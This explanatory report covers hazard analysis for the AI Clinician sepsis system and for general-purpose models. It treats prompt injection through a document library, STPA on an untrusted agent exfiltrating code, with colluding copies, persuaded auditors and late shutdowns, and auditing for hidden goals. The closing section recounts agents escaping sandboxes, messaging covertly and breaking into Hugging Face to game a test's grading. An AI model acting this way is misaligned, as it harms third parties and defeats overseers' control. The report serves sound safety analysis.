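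In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a system that recommends these doses. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) counted how often it would recommend something plainly dangerous. Their team included developers of the system and safety researchers from York.

### How the system learns its doses

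The AI Clinician's developers used reinforcement learning instead of writing treatment rules. In reinforcement learning, software works out from experience which actions lead to a reward. A chess program can get this experience by playing, but a medical system cannot experiment on patients, so the AI Clinician learned from the records of past patients.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how the system was developed. The developers used data from 17,083 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. They divided each patient's data into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states, or groups of similar patient conditions. In each state, the system chooses among 25 combinations of doses. The developers rewarded it when the patient was alive after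 90 days and penalised it when the patient had died.

For each state *s* and dose *a*, the software estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect from giving that dose now and choosing the best doses afterwards. In Q-learning, the method Festor and colleagues used when they retrained the system, the software goes through the records and moves each estimate towards

*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

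Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the patient's next state, and the maximum is over the doses available in that state. The factor *γ* can give later rewards less weight. A patient's survival gradually raises the value of the doses that came before it. The resulting policy recommends the dose with the highest *Q* in each state.

Anyone can list the 750 recommendations, but the design does not show which are dangerous. The states are statistical groups, and each dose is based on what happened to earlier patients. If doctors often leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who are otherwise fairly well, and most of these patients recover, the software may learn that low blood pressure needs no treatment. Gaps in the records can also mislead it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid lost through the skin and breath, which electronic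 records omit. The system may then recommend more fluid even when any doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much.

### Turning four dangers into counts

Doctors who disagree about the ideal dose can still agree that some doses are dangerous. Festor and colleagues drew on expert opinion and the literature to name four dangerous decisions, which were giving too little or too much of either treatment. To count instances of these decisions, they had to define both the patient's condition and the decision using quantities in the records.

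| Scenario | Patient's condition | Dangerous decision | Times the condition occurred | Times clinicians took the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Mean blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean blood pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
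| D | Mean blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Pressures are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a poor indicator of how much fluid a patient needs, but it was the best one available in the data. Doctors don't agree on a threshold for low or high blood pressure, so the team repeated its comparisons over a range of thresholds.

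Some of the decisions behind the clinicians' high rates were probably deliberate. In scenario A, clinicians were more likely to withhold treatment from patients with less organ failure and no sedation, whose low blood pressure they may have chosen to tolerate. After some brain haemorrhages, doctors raise blood pressure on purpose. The data also include some dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors had left untreated, although the team tried to exclude them. The counts therefore measure how often a decision fits a description of danger, not how often it was a mistake.

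The AI Clinician chose the dangerous decision less often than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D. In scenario C the difference was not statistically significant. For *N* cases, the test statistic is

*z* = (*p*AI − *p*human) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

where *p* is the average of the two proportions, and a value beyond about 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5 per cent level. With the 29,089 cases in scenario A, a difference of 0.8 percentage points is enough. With the 661 in scenario C, it takes about 5.4 points, so the system could have been noticeably better or worse than the clinicians there without the test showing it. The formula also treats every case as independent. Many cases come from the same patients, so the evidence is weaker than the numbers suggest.

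### Changing the reward

The team then changed the score the system was learning to maximise. They subtracted 30 points each time a clinician in the records had taken one of the four decisions, and retrained the system. They had found by trial and error that 30 points were enough to change the policy.

| | Dangerous decisions | Share of all 984,269 decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
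| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

(The clinicians' decisions in the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than this total. One decision can fit two scenarios, which may explain the gap, but so round a number could also be a misprint.)

Festor and colleagues emphasise that the retrained system made 12 per cent fewer dangerous decisions than the clinicians. But the reduction relative to the original system was less than 6 per cent, and almost 19,000 dangerous recommendations remained.

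An invented example shows how the system can still recommend no treatment for patients with low blood pressure, despite a penalty for doing so. In one state, giving no treatment has a value of 60 and a low dose has a value of 40. If every patient in that state has a blood pressure below 55, the penalty reduces the value of no treatment to 30, and the system switches to the low dose. But if only half of them do, the average penalty is 15. No treatment is still worth 45, so the system recommends it to everyone in the state, including the patients with low pressure.

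A fixed rule that blocks the four decisions would remove them completely. It would also block the exceptions, such as raised pressure after a brain haemorrhage, but a doctor could still order those. For decisions that the team calls "obviously" dangerous, a block seems a better starting point than a penalty.

Using the same four descriptions for training and for testing causes another problem. Even the smallest vasopressor dose takes a recommendation out of scenario A, and the retrained system recommended more low doses. These may be good treatment, or just enough to avoid the penalty. If some patients did not need them, scenario B would not show it, because it counts only the maximum dose.

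### York's guidance and the English hazard log

The study follows Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), guidance that researchers at York published in 2021. AMLAS has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. The evidence from each stage goes into a safety case. A reader should be able to trace each requirement back to a hazard of the whole system, here a patient receiving a harmful dose, and forward to a test result. The four scenarios connect the hazard, the requirements and the test results, and the retraining is an example of how the guidance feeds test results back into design.

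Festor and colleagues did not cover every stage. They referred to the original AI Clinician publication for data management and left hospital testing for later. They also used the training data to count dangerous recommendations before and after retraining, whereas AMLAS calls for verification on data that the developers have not used.

A company supplying such a system to hospitals in England would also have to meet DCB0129, the clinical safety standard for makers of health software. It requires a hazard log and a clinical safety case report, overseen by a qualified clinician. The study's table of scenarios could start this log. It lists each hazard with its effect on patients, its frequency, the design change, the new evidence and the remaining caveats. The caveats column improves on the American military log, which has no field for the strength of the evidence. The table still needs an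 owner and a trigger point for each hazard.

### What past records cannot settle

The four hazards are now recognised, and their frequency in one set of records is known. Their effect on patients is still unknown, because the records show only what happened after the doctors' decisions, not what would have happened if the doctors had followed the system's advice.

Researchers try to fill this gap with off-policy evaluation, which estimates the results of one policy from records of another. One approach gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the system would have recommended, but such patients become scarce as the number of decisions grows. If doctors and the system agree half the time, independently at each step, only one patient in 1,024 will have received the recommended dose ten times in a row, or about 17 of the 17,083 patients.

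This kind of estimate gave the original policy a value of 99.5, the retrained policy 90 and the clinicians' own policy 0. Part of the drop to 90 is automatic, because the new reward includes penalties. The large lead over the clinicians is harder to believe, and Festor and colleagues did not assess whether patients fared better after the decisions classed as safe.

They also list hazards they did not count, such as giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure. A team could add these to the tests in the same way, but any list of dangerous doses would miss some errors.

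Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) reports that Shengpu Tang and colleagues examined papers on reinforcement learning for sepsis and found that 80 per cent had paired treatments with patients' conditions from the wrong time. Suppose a block of patient data runs from 8 a.m. to noon, and a doctor starts a vasopressor at 9 because the patient's blood pressure has dropped. The average blood pressure for the block includes three hours on the drug. If developers pair this average with the decision at 9, the software treats the result of the treatment as the reason for it. Developers can fix this by pairing each treatment with the patient's condition in the previous block.

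In simulations, systems with the error gave too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states and had no effect on mortality. Correcting the error reduced mortality by 8 to 10 per cent. The error stays hidden if the test data contain it too. Tang said the team had made the same mistake in its earlier work.

Emory does not name the AI Clinician, but the system learned from four-hour blocks, so its developers have good reason to log the hazard and check for it. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, call hazards like this "procedural" because they come from developers' choices. Such hazards are hard to measure, so the paper suggests requiring developers to document the reasons for their choices. A written explanation of how treatments line up with patients' conditions would have given a reviewer something to challenge.

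### Whether doctors stop dangerous advice

The AI Clinician only advises, so a doctor could catch its mistakes. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients and prescribed doses for the next hour, then saw the AI's advice and could change the prescription. Finally, they said whether they would stop the advice if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers had written all the advice themselves and made it unsafe for two of the six patients.

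The doctors stopped 83 per cent of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the 152 safe ones. The study's abstract gives 92 per cent for the unsafe ones, but that includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the advice. Counting these is generous, because doctors had wanted a senior opinion in 40 per cent of trials before they saw any advice, and a real ward may not have a senior doctor free. The nurse also followed a script to try to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation, and persuaded two junior doctors to accept it.

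The AI's explanations did not seem to help. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors, who looked more at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, but no more at its explanations or the patient's chart.

If 1.9 per cent of recommendations are dangerous and doctors miss 17 per cent of those, about 0.3 per cent would get past doctors, but this is probably an underestimate because the researchers deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports that doctors in a pilot agreed with 93 per cent of the safe and unsafe labels. In scenario A, by contrast, clinicians had made the dangerous decision themselves more than half the time, so they would probably let the AI repeat an error it had learned from them.

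Unsafe advice was also much more common in the simulation than the counts suggest it would be on a ward. If 20 recommendations in 1,000 were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 17 unsafe recommendations and 284 safe ones. Doctors who found that most of the advice they stopped was safe might well stop it less often.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, looked at harder cases. In the records of 6,928 patients, an AI system's advice was better than the doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American doctors six complex decisions. The doctors corrected much of the bad advice. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56 per cent of the time, while always following the advice would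 have achieved only 32 per cent. But they found no significant difference between doctors with any form of AI advice and doctors with none.

### Towards the bedside

Few medical systems of this kind have been tested beyond historical records. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviewed 50 studies published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 relied entirely on historical data, and only three included a prospective trial with patients.

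A 2025 study described in *ABC'S of AI* used such data to project 19 per cent lower odds of death with a model for timing vasopressin, one of the vasopressors. *Septischer Schock* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, November 2026) reported that giving vasopressin earlier does not reduce mortality. A model that times the drug for each patient might still do better, but only a trial could show that.

Regulators have moved faster on sepsis detection than on treatment. In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a tool from Johns Hopkins University that warns of sepsis early, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026). The tool does not recommend doses, so its clearance is not evidence for the AI Clinician.

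Imperial College London planned to bring the AI Clinician to the bedside in two steps. In the first, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, the software would process current patients' data in "shadow mode", without showing its advice to the doctors on duty. Other doctors would judge whether each recommended dose was too low, appropriate or too high. This can reveal bad advice in British hospitals, whose patients and practices may differ from those in Boston, without putting anyone at risk. It cannot show how following the advice would affect patients.

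In the second step, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, doctors in four intensive-care units would see the advice in real time. The plan was to enrol 64 participants and test whether the system could run on a working ward, before a large randomised trial measured its effect on patients. Imperial gave June 2023 as the completion date, but the registry entry dates from February of that year and the study's status is now "unknown". No results appear to have been published from either step, so the effect of the advice on patients is still not known more than three years after the planned completion date.

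## Hazard identification for general-purpose AI models

General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, have no fixed task, so nobody can check all their outputs one by one, as anyone can with the AI Clinician's 750 recommendations. The same model may draft a contract and test a company's software, and its developer cannot foresee most of what customers will ask it to do.

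HAZOP and FMEA start from a list of a system's parts, but engineers cannot easily divide a language model into parts with separate jobs. A list of its functions would soon be outdated, because further training can produce abilities developers did not plan, and users connect the model to new tools and find new uses for it. An ability can also be both useful and dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that can tutor chemistry students can also help someone who wants to do harm.

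Analysts therefore need another starting point. Researchers have tried the model's properties, the controls around it, and its behaviour in open-ended tests.

### Probabilistic risk assessment without failure records

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from the model's properties. They sort risks by awareness and understanding, and suggest different work for each category.

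| State | Example | Suggested work |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | A model exploits a flaw in its reward in a way that tests can reproduce | Measure it |
| Known unknown | Developers expect new abilities in larger models but cannot say which | Build scenarios and projections |
| Unknown known | Theory predicts a failure that current tests do not cover | Monitor use and review assumptions |
| Unknown unknown | Several factors combine in a way nobody has foreseen | Explore failures, reassess often and leave a margin |

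Assessors identify hazards by going through a list of about sixty "aspects" in four categories. Capabilities are what the model can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is the information it has on risky subjects, such as biology. Affordances are the tools, access and settings that let it act. Impact domains are the people, institutions and ecosystems it could harm.

Assessors first treat each aspect as a bottleneck. They imagine it at its highest plausible level, leave everything else unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible. For example, they might ask what the model could do with its current knowledge and tools if it were much better at planning.

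Hazard identification covers harm from both competence, when a model succeeds at something nobody wanted, and incompetence, when it fails at something somebody did want. The two can combine, as when a model plans well but misunderstands a safety rule and then carries out an unsafe plan efficiently.

Finally, assessors can look for pairs of aspects that are more dangerous together. Sixty aspects form 1,770 pairs, and the number of pairs grows as quickly as it does with Leong's HOT-PIE checklist. Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors work with ten broader groups instead, which form only 45 pairs. They chose breadth over depth because they think assessors too often study a few familiar dangers in great detail.

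### One hazard from source to score

Many companies give an AI assistant a library of documents to consult before it answers. Wisakanto and colleagues use an attack on such a library to illustrate how they trace a path from the model to the harm.

| Element of the path | In this example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The assistant can add outside documents to its library |
| Hazard close to the source | An attacker supplies a document containing hidden instructions |
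| Intermediate step | The assistant processes the document and stores it |
| Propagation | The assistant retrieves the document for a routine question and follows the instructions |
| Hazard close to the harm | The assistant sends sensitive data to an outsider |
| Terminal aspect | People's privacy and security |

Assessors can build the path forwards, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. To work backwards from leaked data, they would ask what the assistant must be able to do for the leak to happen.

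They then rate the severity on six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and the likelihood on nine. The top likelihood level covers odds between 1:1 and 1:10, and the bottom one covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. They choose the likelihood level by estimating the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying these probabilities.

Suppose the assessors put the chance that somebody plants such a document within a year at 20 per cent, and the chance that the assistant then retrieves it at 50 per cent. In tests, the assistant obeys hidden instructions 30 per cent of the time. The assessors think the company's filters would miss half of the resulting messages. With these invented figures, the probability of a leak is

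0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015

or 1.5 per cent, somewhat below the top level. Only the 30 per cent comes from a measurement, and Wisakanto and colleagues would treat even that as partial evidence, because the test conditions may differ from real use. If each of the other three figures could be three times too high or too low (but never above 100 per cent), the answer could lie anywhere between 0.06 and 18 per cent.

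The assessors have to record their assumptions, the quality of the evidence, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. This is an improvement on the MIL-STD-882E hazard log. But the report card gives a single risk level for each group of aspects, so a manager who reads only the report card will not see the range of possible levels.

The report card scores each group of scenarios by its highest level instead of adding the levels up. This understates the danger from many moderate hazards. Ten independent scenarios with a 5 per cent chance each give a 40 per cent chance that at least one will happen, yet they get the same score as one of them alone. But the rule also weakens the incentive to keep quiet about new hazards. Every hazard that the airport shuttle's engineers recognised raised their total, whereas a new hazard changes the report card's score only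 if it is worse than the worst one already listed.

### Should anyone put numbers on these hazards?

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, think it is too early to estimate numerically the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop what an AI system is doing in time to prevent serious harm. Analysts have no established way to break such an event into steps they can quantify, no catastrophe of this kind has happened yet, and tests of what models tend to do are still immature. Carlucci and colleagues therefore do not rank the hazards they find, because a ranking based on public information would look better founded than it is.

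Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their estimates are subjective and that another team might not reproduce them. They argue that someone has to decide about the model anyway, and that an order-of-magnitude estimate with written reasons is easier to challenge than the word "plausible". They have the team discuss large disagreements and keep the highest well-supported estimate, so that any error is more likely to be on the cautious side.

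Each position is reasonable for a different use. A team can use rough levels to decide which of its own scenarios to investigate first, since the same people made all the estimates. It should not use them to claim that a model meets a fixed safety limit. In the example above, a limit of 2 per cent would fall inside the range, so the team could not tell from the calculation whether the assistant met it.

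### STPA: analysing the controls instead of the model

A company can list the people and software that are supposed to control a general-purpose model, even though nobody can list everything the model might do. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) starts from the list of people and software.

In a hypothetical scenario, an AI company uses an agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools, to help with its research. The agent can edit the company's code and browse the web, and the company does not know whether it can trust the agent. Korbak and colleagues had already sketched a safety case for this scenario, and Mylius used STPA to look for ways the agent could still send secret code outside the company.

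In the control diagram, a weaker model that the company trusts and a second copy of the agent both review the agent's work, though the copy might collude with the agent. A human auditor examines suspicious work. Software called a scaffold passes material between the models and the auditor and resets the agent's memory. A group of developers, the blue team, maintains these safeguards and can shut down the deployment.

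Applied to the command to shut down, the usual STPA questions give four possibilities:

| Question | Unsafe version of the shutdown command |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives it? | Code is leaking and the agent keeps running |
| What if somebody gives it wrongly? | The blue team shuts down the agent when nothing has leaked |
| What if it comes at the wrong time? | The blue team waits after detecting an attempt to steal code |
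| What if it lasts too long? | The agent stays off after the blue team has dealt with the problem |

The late shutdown leads to the most useful scenario. The blue team detects an attempted theft, but the agent is in the middle of important research and the company is competing with others. Managers decide to let the agent finish under closer monitoring. The security staff disagree but lack the authority to overrule them, and the theft succeeds. All the equipment works in this scenario, and testing the model more thoroughly would not reveal the problem. The company has to decide in advance who can order a shutdown, and it has to protect that person from pressure.

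Other scenarios involve an incomplete memory reset and an auditor whom the agent persuades to approve its work. Mylius notes that Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive and that another systematic method might have found the same gaps. Mylius recommends a small pilot within a company and cites one at Google on service reliability. In that pilot, two engineers working only part-time for five months found defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though this estimate was made in hindsight.

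### Late commands and missing owners

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a similar case, an agent that writes code inside a generic AI company. They assumed realistic safeguards, based on what developers have published, and asked what could still go wrong. They too found that a command to stop the agent might come too late, because the company decides slowly or because the warning is slow to reach the person in charge.

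The published material describes monitoring with a delay of about 30 minutes. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds can take 180 actions in that time. Some companies review an agent's work only after it has finished a session, so a warning may arrive when the new code is already in use.

Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods. In one of these, they read companies' safety frameworks as if they were early design documents and looked for missing parts. Four important tasks, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting a model, had no named owner. The documents named somebody who could temporarily widen a model's use, but nobody with the matching authority to narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may well have assigned these tasks internally, but outsiders cannot check.

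The other method is to examine how safeguards weaken through ordinary work. Staff remove alarms that have never caught anything, exceptions to the rules accumulate, and reviewers have more code to check in the same number of hours. Each change may be sensible, but together they reduce the margin of safety. Replacing the model can have the same effect at once, because the monitoring still suits the old one. A model replacement should therefore be a trigger point for every hazard whose evidence came from the old model.

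The analysis used public documents and does not confirm that the hazards exist at any particular company. Carlucci and colleagues expect other analysts to draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues also used language models to suggest scenarios. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool of that kind and identifies hazards such as a report that goes out before anyone has resolved its errors.

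STPA suits an agent used inside one company because that company can draw the whole control diagram. It is harder to use for a model sold to the public, because thousands of customers build the model into their own products, each with different controls, and the developer sees few of them.

### Open-ended tests and automated auditors

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. In open-ended red teaming, testers do not work from a fixed list of failures, so they can find behaviour that no analyst had anticipated. Developers increasingly use other AI models for this work, because a model can try far more conversations than a person.

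Some automated tools look for new forms of a known problem. Yu and colleagues give GPTFuzz and WildTeaming as examples, which search for new ways around a model's safeguards. Other work comes closer to searching for unrecognised hazards. Perez and colleagues had language models write the tests, and found some behaviours that become worse as models grow larger. LLMArena put several models together and found herding, in which the models follow one another.

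Researchers can measure how much an automated auditor misses by planting a fault in a model and checking whether the auditor finds it. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) did this with a model trained to pursue a hidden goal. A single investigation by the auditing agent found the underlying cause 13 per cent of the time. Combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42 per cent. A clean result from one such audit is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden fault. Faults that arise by accident may also be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

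False alarms need to be measured separately, on models or behaviours known to be harmless. They matter because real faults are rare. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 behaviours, of which 10 are real faults, and flags 70 per cent of the faults and 5 per cent of the harmless behaviours. It will report 7 faults and about 50 false alarms, so people must check about eight reports for each real fault. Checking that many may be worth the effort before a major release, even though Paltrinieri expects false alarms to cause mistrust.

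Red teaming can prove that a model can do something, but not that it cannot. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that testers often fail to bring out everything a model can do. The Good–Turing estimate could help here too, though it would describe the testers' prompts, not ordinary users' prompts. Models that can recognise a test may behave better in it than in use, which weakens the evidence used for resolution.

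### What safety benchmarks cover

A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in January 2026 and assigned each to one of the four states of knowledge.

| State of knowledge | Benchmarks | Share | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | 170 | 81% | Fixed prompts that test for bias or unsafe answers |
| Known unknowns | 33 | 16% | Automated searches for new forms of a known risk |
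| Unknown knowns | 5 | 2% | Problems documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety risks |
| Unknown unknowns | 2 | 1% | Methods that can reveal behaviour nobody predicted |

One of the five benchmarks on unknown knowns covers self-driving cars in conditions unlike their training data. Engineers have studied this problem for years, but safety tests of general-purpose models seldom include it. The same kind of gap between fields left petrol explosions out of Buncefield's safety report.

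A standard test needs a definition of failure before anyone runs it, so most benchmarks will inevitably cover known risks. They are mainly tools for resolution, giving developers a repeatable way to measure a hazard they have already recognised, and it is not in itself a fault that 170 benchmarks attempt this. The count also gives a little-used benchmark the same weight as one that every major developer runs. It is a mistake to treat a good score as an assessment of the whole model, and an easy one to make with many benchmarks, since only 72 of the 210 come with documentation of their blind spots.

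They are also worse at resolution than their number suggests. Yu and colleagues found that 166 rely on the share of tests that a model passes or fails. Only 36 grade harm by severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

A failure rate also needs to take account of how often people make the request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the two:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

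Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests of each of two kinds. If one kind makes up 1 in 100 of all requests and the other 1 in 10,000, then in every million requests the model will give about 500 dangerous answers to the first kind and 5 to the second, even though its benchmark scores for the two are identical. This calculation leaves out severity, and the rarer kind could easily be the more harmful, for example if the answers help somebody build a weapon.

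### What the EU's code requires

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires developers who sign it to search for risks beyond those it names. Signing is voluntary, and developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter, which covers the most capable models, names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

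Signatories must also list other risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must consider what they know about the model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office. They then analyse these risks and decide which are "systemic", meaning broadly that they come from the model's advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm.

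The developer treats a risk that passes this step much like an unresolved hazard in a good log. The developer writes scenarios for it, gathers evidence, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and continues monitoring after release. Some of the tests must be open-ended, to find unexpected behaviour. The developer compares the results with acceptance criteria, allowing a safety margin, and must add safeguards or hold back the model if the risk is not acceptable. The code also calls for lighter tests at trigger points, which may depend on time, computing power used in training, or new tools and users.

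The weak point is that the developer decides which risks are systemic. If it wrongly judges a risk too small or too ordinary, it excludes that risk before any of this work begins. This could become another case of silent dismissal unless the developer publishes the risks it rejected and its reasons.

The code also leaves the choice of method largely to the developer. A company could compile its list using STPA, the aspects Wisakanto and colleagues describe, or just a short discussion, and the resulting lists would probably differ substantially.

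### Thresholds for named capabilities

Companies' own safety frameworks mostly start from a named dangerous capability, set a threshold for it, and say what safeguards the company will need if a model reaches that threshold. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does this for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework, which it extended to cover harmful manipulation in September 2025. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, gives a larger role to regular Risk Reports, where the company can add dangers that the policy does not name.

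Thresholds help because a company sets these trigger points before it has a finished model and a launch date to defend. The Shuttle's managers had no such trigger point for cold weather. A limited list also lets a company assign its best people to the dangers that could do the most damage.

Someone has to identify a hazard before it can be assessed. Mylius found that the frameworks of early 2025 mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasting, but described no systematic method for identifying hazards. Naming a broad subject is also not enough, since OpenAI had listed cyber offence well before its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

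OpenAI's framework places less understood dangers in what it calls research categories. These are effectively unresolved hazards, and they include models that deliberately do badly in tests and models that undermine their safeguards. To move up to a tracked category with thresholds, a danger must be measurable, among other criteria. This requirement is understandable, since nobody can tell when a model has crossed a threshold that can't be measured, but it means that the dangers the company understands least have no threshold to stop a release. A deadline for the company to either find a measurement or restrict the model would partly fill this gap.

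OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed the EU's code, so they need both approaches. They can use the code's search to find new entries for the list, and use the thresholds to commit to acting on those entries.

### Safety cases and where they begin

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases for advanced AI partly because they start from too few hazards. Most start from catastrophe, which Clymer and colleagues, for example, define as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths.

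Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model pursuing a slightly different goal from the one its developers intended counts as a hazard only when the expected damage reaches billions of dollars. In other industries, engineers record a hazard first and then rate its severity. A team that applies the severity limit first may never record a fault that looks minor in today's model but could be disastrous in a more capable one.

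Their larger complaint is that safety cases for AI come too late, mostly arguing that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found nothing seriously wrong. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it did not crash in testing. They want the safety case to begin before training, with decisions such as whether to remove information about weapons from the training data, and to continue until the model is withdrawn. They also recommend hazard logs and think that developers' published tests and safety reports are a good start.

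Mylius had already defended narrow safety cases, arguing that if a company knows of a few hazards that could do enormous damage, it should work on preventing those before it tries to cover everything. This is sensible advice about the order of work, but it does not justify leaving the other hazards out of the log, since adding an entry takes little effort. Feakins and colleagues analyse only two hazards in their worked example, weapons-related capabilities and a model that hides its real aims, so the example shows how to argue about a hazard over the life of a model but not how to find more hazards.

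The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because engineers can calculate from a wing's design how much load it will bear, but AI developers cannot yet predict from a training plan how the finished model will behave. The safety argument for an AI model therefore has to rely more on testing. Training records still help testers recognize hazards. If a team has noted that it rewarded a model for pleasing its users, testers know to check whether the model tells people what they want to hear.

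## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, a test meant to measure a hazard caused the harm itself. OpenAI was measuring how well its AI models could attack computer systems when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used AI tools to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions they could investigate, and could remove non-public information from their report.

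### From a test to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives software with a known weakness and has to exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking.

The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and had no direct internet access. They could install software only through an internal package service, which fetched it from outside. Agents found flaws in this service that let them reach the internet. They also used the service to leave messages for other agents, which they wrote in the names of folders they created there.

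| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet and set up the message board |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and shares them |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
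| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The agents used the exposed credentials to upload datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential information and, later, run the agents' commands. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

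Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly identified the attacker as a system of AI agents, but the company did not know which model the agents used. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, whose safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. The staff therefore used a model they could run on their own machines.

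OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July concerned agents that had broken into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account where the agents had stored files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion.

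### What the agents were after

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. According to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Some refused, including one that wrote in its reasoning that the others were "clearly unethical".

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. Agents on the message board had already worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag.

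The right remedy depends on the agents' motive. If agents want solutions, a company can keep the solutions away from them. That would not have stopped agents that already had the flags and wanted to know how to make them look legitimate.

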